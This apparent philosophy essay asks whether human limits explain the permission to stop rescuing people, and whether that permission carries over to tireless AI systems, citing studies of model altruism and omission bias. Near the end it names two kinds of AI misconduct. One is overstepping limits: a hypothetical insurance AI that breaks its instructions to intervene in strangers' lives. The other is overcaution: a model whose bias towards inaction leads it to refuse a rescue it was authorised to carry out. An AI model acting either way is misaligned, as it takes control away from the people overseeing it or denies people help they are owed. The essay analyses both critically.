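If the immortal lives in abundance, every play will be staged again, and its friends are immortal too. Spending an evening rescuing children from ponds only postpones the theatre, while a drowning child can't wait, so on any one evening the immortal has a weaker excuse than Lisa for not helping. But if it helps every evening and there is always another child to save, the delays never end and it will never see a play. Removing mortality can make each rescue a smaller sacrifice, but the problem of the total sacrifice remains.

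### Virtue without death

In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Nussbaum argued that removing mortality would also remove several virtues as we know them. In her view, courage is partly a way of facing death, and moderation controls appetites that could make us ill and eventually kill us. Justice and generosity matter so much because they concern things people need to stay alive, such as food.

Fischer (1999) replies in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* that immortals could show courage by risking terrible pain or separation from people they love. They could still work hard at a marriage, since the misery of a failed one might last indefinitely. Fischer suggests, more lightly, that immortal philosophers would still care about publishing in good journals and could face any number of rejections. Ferrero notes that Nussbaum later recanted the view that death gives life its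 value.

It matters whose mortality we remove in cases of repeated rescue. Nussbaum, in her argument about justice, imagines that nobody needs food to live. In the pond case, only the rescuer is immortal. However long the rescuer lives, the children still need someone to pull them out, and justice is urgent because of that need. Even immortal children would need rescuing, since they might otherwise choke underwater for ever.

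Generosity may depend more on the giver. In *And All Shall Be Changed*, a paper about virtue in the Christian afterlife, Bierson imagines an "infinitillionaire" who can never be financially generous because no gift is a sacrifice. Bierson also distinguishes having a virtue from having a use for it. A god who never faces danger could still be brave if it would risk its life as a mortal. Similarly, an infinitillionaire might have a generous character that its wealth gave it no chance to show.

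A rescuer with unlimited time and hands would be in a similar position. It would sacrifice nothing by saving a child, so we would have little reason to admire it, and it would have no excuse for refusing. Moderates say that Lisa's rescues eventually become admirable and optional, but this rescuer's would never become either, provided it had a duty to rescue in the first place.

### Whether a rescuer who needs nothing owes anything

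Human limits might be part of the reason we have duties to each other at all. In *Of Justice*, a section of the 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume claims that justice, which for him is chiefly respect for property and agreements, exists only because it is useful. If nature supplied everything people wanted, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. If people cared about others as much as themselves, they wouldn't need promises or fences. In a famine or a shipwreck, people may take what they need to survive. Justice is useful because human life usually falls between these extremes.

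Hume's view is a problem for moderates who say that Lisa may stop because her time belongs to her. We don't treat air as property, because there is plenty for everyone, and a rescuer with endless spare capacity might have equally little reason to claim its hours as its own. Extreme need also weakens such claims, and the ponds are a permanent emergency. Hume notes that in a shortage the authorities open private granaries without asking the owners.

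People with the unlimited sympathy Hume imagined would hardly argue about permission. Lisa would feel each child's terror as if it were her own and would want to go back. The children would feel her suffering in the same way, and would object only to rescues that hurt her more than they helped them.

But Hume thinks that with abundance, justice would disappear while every other social virtue flourished. He also imagines rational creatures so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. We would owe them no justice, but "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls this passage controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power. Small children in danger have no power over an immortal rescuer, so on Hume's view the rescuer would have to save them out of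 humanity rather than justice.

Hume says that a person who could meet every need alone, and had no dealings with others, would be incapable of justice. But he also supposes that such a person would love only himself. A rescuer that needed nothing could still care about the children, and so might still help them out of humanity.

Kant ties the duty to help more closely to human dependence. He argues that someone with a policy of never helping others couldn't will that everyone follow it, because they may need help themselves one day. If this is read as advice to help others now so that they will help you later, the argument would fail if a strong person preferred to take the risk.

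In a 1984 article, Barbara Herman reads Kant differently. According to *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012) and the post before it, Herman argues that we have some ends we can't give up and won't always be able to achieve with our own powers and tools. Since we may need other people, we can't rationally will a world in which nobody helps, however good our chances of managing alone. Kant's basic principle applies to all rational beings but needn't give them all the same duties. Herman accepts that rational beings who didn't depend on one another might have no duty of mutual aid.

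Herman also bases the limit of the duty to aid on human needs. Aid is meant to support people as rational agents, and we can sometimes refuse it because helping may threaten our own agency. Lisa has a reason to rescue others because she may someday need rescuing herself, but rescuing people without end would leave her unable to pursue anything else. A being that never needed help, and whose agency nothing could threaten, would have neither this reason to help nor Lisa's excuse for stopping.

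On Herman's argument, a rescuer without limits might have no duty of mutual aid at all, rather than a limitless one. Sticker similarly argues that Kant's case for helping depends on our own concern to be saved from distress, and that Kant couldn't establish the duty for beings like us if we lacked that concern.

Removing the four human limits doesn't produce such a being, though. A tireless immortal could be trapped under a collapsed building and might have to wait far longer than any human could. Ferrero points out that immortals could also suffer pain, disappointment and betrayal. Sticker adds that someone with no interest in survival might still want help with other ends, and that something with no ends would hardly count as an agent. Herman's argument would therefore cover most of the immortal rescuers we can imagine.

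Kant may also have other grounds for the duty to help others and for limiting it. Moran finds two arguments in Kant for helping others, one from human neediness and one from the demand to universalise our desire for happiness. The second might apply to someone who wanted to be happy but never needed help. Vogt argues that, for Kant, the duty to develop our own abilities significantly limits our duties to others. A rescuer that never tired could still have talents to develop, so it might have a duty to leave the ponds sometimes.

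That duty doesn't excuse every refusal. Sticker imagines someone who comes across a drowning child and plays a funeral march to practise the violin. The violinist is developing a talent, but has clearly done the wrong thing. Sticker argues that distress is central to why we must help others, so someone who has really made other people's happiness their end will give that distress great weight. Vogt's limit is therefore more promising as a reason to keep some hours free than as a reason to ignore a drowning child.

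A simpler reply to Herman is that the child's need is enough. At the single pond, nobody asks whether the walker might ever need rescuing. If we learned that the walker was invulnerable, we would probably judge a refusal more harshly, because no danger would excuse it. Singer's principle fits this judgement, since it depends only on what the walker could prevent and what the walker would have to sacrifice to prevent it.

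Some Kantians also start from the person in need. *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers* argues that every human who needs aid has a right to it, and makes a similar case for animals, even though they can't promise to help us in return. But these rights hold in the first instance against humanity as a whole, so it would take a further argument to show that they bind a rescuer that isn't human. *The Duty to Care* holds that serious needs matter morally because agency is good, but it also appeals to our dependence on each other to explain the duty to meet them.

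If need is enough to create a duty to help, removing a rescuer's limits can remove its reasons for stopping but not its reason to help. But if Herman's argument provides the only ground for the duty, an invulnerable walker who needed nobody could leave the first child in the pond without breaking any duty of mutual aid, though we could still call the walker unkind.

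## Which of these limits AI systems have, and whose intuitions they repeat

A language model does not get tired from helping people. Once a developer has finished training it, its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) normally stay fixed while people use it, so the thousandth person to write to it in a day reaches the same model as the first.

Something a little like fatigue can happen to a model in a long conversation. It can take in only so much text at once, and it tends to lose track of details as the text gets longer. But the user can solve this by starting a new conversation, while Lisa has no similar way to recover from thirty years at the ponds.

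A model can also sound numb. It learned to write partly from people with compassion fatigue, so it can probably imitate an exhausted nurse convincingly, but that doesn't mean anything has blunted its concern. It is an open question whether AI systems have any concern to blunt, and whether they have interests of their own that endless rescue could harm.

### Capacity and endings

Of the four human limits, present AI systems most clearly share scarce attention. A company can run many copies of a model at once, but each copy needs chips and electricity, and a chip busy with one task has less capacity for others. Like the rescuer with ten pairs of hands, ten thousand copies of a model have spare capacity only until enough people need help. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* adds that current AI systems, like people, often take shortcuts. They may consider only some of the relevant cases because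 considering them all would take too much time and computing power.

Mortality is harder to compare. Closing a conversation doesn't affect the model, and the user can resume from the saved text a year later. A company that retires a model stops offering it to the public but can keep the weights and run it again. Deleting every copy of the weights would be more like death. Retirement can still cut short whatever the model was doing, and perhaps no one will ever restart it.

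Lisa's evenings are valuable partly because she has a limited number of them. It is less clear what a model would run out of, or whether what it gives up in rescues would add up over one conversation, one running copy or all the copies together. In the doctoral thesis *The possibilities of machine morality*, Pengelly (2023) argues that artificial identity is more flexible than human identity and would let machines try out forms of agency that humans can't.

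### Moral theories for limited minds

Limited capacity might also explain why people hold the moral views they do. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat ethical theories as strategies for agents who can't think everything through.

Kanwal and colleagues picture a moral problem as a network. Each person or group is a point, and a line joins any two that affect each other. An action changes some of the points, and its effects then spread along the lines step by step. The value of the action is the total welfare it produces over all the steps, with later steps counting for less. A perfect reasoner would represent everyone separately and follow the effects forever. A finite reasoner has to choose how many points and lines to track, which Kanwal and colleagues call breadth, and how many steps to look ahead, which they call depth.

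In their simplest model, an agent with breadth *b* and depth *H* pays

cost = *αb* + *βbH*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *α* and *β* are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The cost can't exceed the agent's budget. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that all three constants equal 1 and the budget is 1,000. An agent that tracks 100 points and lines can look nine steps ahead. If it tracks 200, it can look only four steps ahead. With a budget of 10,000, it could track the original 100 for 99 steps, or track 1,000 for nine.

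Kanwal and colleagues illustrate how limited planning can affect a decision, using an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a fifth user who connects them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which fades slowly. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better, at −0.088 compared with −0.297 for sanctioning only the extremists, where zero is the best possible score. If the moderator looks ten steps ahead, the connector's resentment has time to spread through the whole network, and sanctioning only the extremists is clearly better, at −0.581 compared with −0.715. A moderator who couldn't tell the connector from the extremists would never find that option, however far ahead they looked.

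On this account, utilitarians use most of their budget to include as many people as possible, while contractualists consider a few people's objections in depth. Followers of strict rules save effort by ruling out many options before comparing them. Virtue ethicists hardly calculate when they act because they rely on learned dispositions. Kanwal and colleagues rightly call these sketches caricatures, but it is plausible that a moral habit can save thought.

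The debunker's rule of thumb for stopping before collapse would be a habit of this kind. An agent that could accurately predict the effects of each further rescue would have less use for it. Kanwal and colleagues conclude more generally that if human morality reflects human limits, an AI system that imitates human judgements may copy those limits. They would prefer its moral reasoning to expand with its capacity.

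This would help the debunker a great deal if the framework didn't start by assuming a fixed measure of welfare and an ideal agent who does whatever produces the most of it. Lisa is one point in the network, and her evening at the theatre counts only for what it adds to the total. A moderate thinks her prerogative is part of what morality allows, not a rough substitute for a longer calculation. The framework can describe the prerogative as a shortcut only because its ideal leaves the prerogative out. Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any particular moral values, so they would presumably agree that their model can't settle whether the moderate is right.

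The way they discount the future also fits poorly with a case about endless rescue. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite, but at the rate in their example, welfare a hundred steps from now counts less than 1/30,000 as much as welfare today, so even the ideal agent would hardly care about a child who will fall into a pond at step 100.

The budget covers only thinking. Lisa has almost nothing to work out at the ponds, and a much cleverer Lisa would lose just as much with each rescue. More reasoning power might help an agent see what it must do for others, but it wouldn't reduce what the agent loses by doing it.

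### Learning from people who tire

Language models learn from text by people who get tired, numb and old, so a model might repeat the intuition that Lisa may stop rescuing people even though the model never gets tired, numb or old itself. Similarly, a cook who learns every recipe from a cookbook by someone with a nut allergy will leave out nuts, even if the cook can eat them safely.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) raises a similar possibility about pain. The researchers offered language models choices that earned points but came with an imaginary pain or pleasure. The models tended to give more priority to avoiding the pain than to getting the pleasure. The researchers suspect that this reflects cultural biases in the training text, which may influence models especially strongly because they have no bodily needs or survival instinct. If this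 hypothesis is right, it would apply equally well to a model's opinions about rest.

If a model learned from us that it is permissible to stop rescuing people at some point, its agreement with us is poor evidence that this is true. Asking ten thousand copies doesn't help, because they all learned from the same text. We would have more reason to take the model's agreement seriously if it reached the same conclusion from premises that don't depend on human exhaustion, although it could have learned those premises from us as well.

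This doesn't mean developers should train the intuition out. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes deciding whether to keep a human bias in a model by how well it works in practice. By that standard, the answer depends on whose conduct the model is judging. A model gives good advice when it tells a nurse to go home after three shifts, even though the model itself doesn't need sleep. But it would be a mistake to treat the nurse's tiredness as a reason for the model to stop helping.

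### What models say about helping

The available tests don't suggest that models simply repeat ordinary people's resistance to demanding aid. For *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how utilitarian people are. Five of its statements concern impartial beneficence, or helping others equally even when this requires sacrifice. One, which is close to Singer's view, is that it is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that would do a lot of good. The researchers put each statement to each model 60 times, using six versions of the answer options because the way options are presented affects models' answers.

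On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is strong agreement, an earlier sample of 282 people averaged 3.65 for these five statements. Ten of the models scored significantly higher, up to 6.14 for one of Google's small Gemma models. Two large models, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored significantly lower, at 3.13 and 3.15. Two others were close to the human average, and one gave contradictory answers too often to have a meaningful score. Larger models generally agreed with the statements less than smaller ones did. Today's models are so much more capable that it would be unwise to guess their scores from this pattern, though if it has continued, they may be closer to ordinary human views than most of these models were.

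Agreeing with a demanding principle is also different from choosing to help. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares how 24 models describe themselves with what they choose. On average, the models rated their own altruism at 77.5 per cent of the maximum and picked the altruistic option in 65.6 per cent of forced choices. These percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean much by itself. A separate word-association test found a positive association with altruism in all 24 models, but the strength of that association didn't predict how often a model chose to help.

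Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people more directly. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to four models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. In nine of the dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, as when someone must decide whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, and in those the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

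The two results may be connected. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required doing nothing, such as staying in a job they hated that helped a lot of people. The models' extra altruism therefore came almost entirely from cases where helping meant leaving things as they were, whereas rescuing someone from a pond requires action.

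Cheung and colleagues repeated the test with 474 people and new wordings, and then with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. The omission bias appeared both times. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. In the Reddit dilemmas, 404 Media reports, this tendency shifted the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for people.

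Models may not get all their moral habits from human text. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was trained only on text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". At least in this family of models, the biases seem to have come from Meta's attempt to make the model behave well.

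A model that tells Lisa she may stop could have learned to say this from novels and philosophy papers, or from later training that rewarded kind answers. In the second case it would still be repeating a human preference, but one about how chatbots should talk, which has little to do with what anyone owes a drowning child.

### Whether the bias shrinks

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a deer is badly injured and a friend could end its suffering. The friend will kill the deer only if you tell them to in the first version, and will kill it unless you stop them in the second. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping the friend. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, and so seems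 to care more about not acting than about what happens to the deer.

The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the smaller of two Gemma models. The share was lower for larger models than for smaller ones from the same family, falling from 49 to 11 per cent in the Llama family. Gemini's low figure is less impressive because the model chose action both times in another 23 per cent of pairs. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced omission bias, but sometimes pushed them towards acting whatever the outcome.

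These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues picked scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Across the eight models, the average rate was about 30 per cent for those scenarios and 12 per cent for a random sample of the ones they had rejected.

### The hundredth child in a language model

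None of these experiments included a long series of rescues. A few others tested whether the number of lives affects how much a model values them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices to estimate how much the models valued different numbers of things, including human lives, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. On such a curve, the second life saved adds about seventy times as much value as the hundred-and-first.

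This looks like compassion fade, but the researchers chose the shape of the curve before fitting it, so the figure of seventy reflects that choice more than any model's behavior. We also couldn't tell from a low value for the hundred-and-first life whether the model would judge Lisa free to let that child drown.

It is also unclear whether a model has a single set of values to measure. The same researchers found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting, and questions whether such exchange rates are a property of the model.

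*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) lists compassion fade among the biases that researchers have found in models. But the result it cites is that models behave differently when whatever they are evaluating is anonymous. That has no obvious bearing on whether they care less about each child when there are more of them.

A better test would use two versions of the case of the 480 rescues. In one, Lisa has waded in 480 times and must wade in again to save the next child. In the other, she owns a machine that has lifted out 480 children at $200 each, and it will save the next one unless she switches it off. Her losses are the same in both. If a model's answers permit her to walk past the pond but not to switch off the machine, the difference might reflect only a bias against action. People should answer both versions too, since some moderates may see a real moral difference between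 failing to start a rescue and ending one.

Researchers could then replace Lisa with a robot that never tires but loses just as much. If a model excused the robot because it must be exhausted, it would be repeating a human reason that is false of the robot. If it appealed to what the robot had lost, it would be using an argument that some moderates accept for any rescuer. Running the test on models before and after chatbot training would help show where the answers come from. Each question should also appear in two forms, "Must she continue?" and "May she stop?", in case the model tends to answer "no" regardless of the wording.

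### Going beyond duty

Even a model that judged Lisa's case correctly might be wrong to apply the verdict to itself. Pengelly argues that supererogation doesn't easily extend to machines. Human limits restrict how much we can reasonably expect of each other and how far we can pursue moral ideals. Machines don't share those limits, so if they can go beyond duty at all, the reason the extra effort is optional for them would have to be very different.

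A book with the same title, *The Possibilities of Machine Morality*, argues more generally that different kinds of agents occupy different but overlapping parts of morality, and that we easily mistake our part for the whole because every human has human limits. On this view, Lisa may really be free to stop, but we can infer little about machines from her freedom. This is close to the position that human limits justify the permission to stop.

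People who think a tireless rescuer may also stop can accept most of Pengelly's argument. They can explain the permission to stop in other ways, such as Woollard's claim that our time must in some sense belong to us, or Lazar's claim that each of us matters unconditionally. These explanations would apply to a machine with moral status or a rightful claim to its own time. If a machine has neither, it is hard to see what would make its rescues optional.

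Supererogation means going beyond one's duty, so it also doesn't apply to something that has no duties, such as a sprinkler that puts out a fire. If an AI system is more like a sprinkler than a lifeguard, we should ask what the people running it owe the hundredth child, not what the system owes.

Pengelly thinks we don't understand machine agency well enough to judge how culpable a machine is or to blame it effectively. That is a problem for Chappell's theory, one of those that let Lisa stop, because its ceiling on effort depends on when someone would deserve blame. If Pengelly is right, we can't use the theory to say when a machine may stop.

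This difficulty matters in practice for anyone building our idea of supererogation into an AI system. *Accounting for Context* (2026) suggests that a system should have less confidence in a moral theory's recommendation when the theory demands something supererogatory. Its example is jumping into a stormy sea to save someone from drowning, which is clearly good but more than we can reasonably expect of anyone. The jump is optional because it endangers the person who jumps. A rescue drone hovering above the waves would face no comparable danger, so a system that had learned to label sea rescues "optional" would be wrong about the drone. To judge both cases correctly, the system would need to know who was acting and what they risked.

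### Limits that come from a role

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to answer questions about claims. The system never tires and has spare capacity, which it could use to search the internet for strangers in trouble, ring their relatives and move money to those who needed it most. If fatigue and lost welfare were the only reasons to limit rescue, the system would seem obliged to do this.

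There are better reasons to hold the AI system back. It might misunderstand a stranger's situation, and every copy might make the same mistake at once. The strangers haven't agreed to let it intervene in their lives, and the company's staff can't correct actions they don't know about. If it broke its instructions in order to do good, they would also find it hard to tell that from a malfunction. For similar reasons, a medical student may not operate alone, even when well rested.

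A developer who forbids a model to intervene uninvited can justify the rule with reasons like these, without appealing to human exhaustion. So even if the debunker is right that fatigue explains why we let Lisa stop, that doesn't undermine the rule.

The rule is also a different kind of limit from the permission to stop. Lisa may go home, but she may also stay and save another child, and we would admire her for it. The insurance system's role forbids it to go on. That limit would disappear if the role changed. If a coastguard put the same system in charge of rescue drones and told it to save everyone it could, its role would give it no reason to stop, however many swimmers it had already saved.

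Omission bias in a model could easily look like respect for its role, since both can lead it to do nothing. But if someone with authority over the model told it to act, a model keeping to its role would send the drones, while one with omission bias might still give a reason to leave them on the beach.
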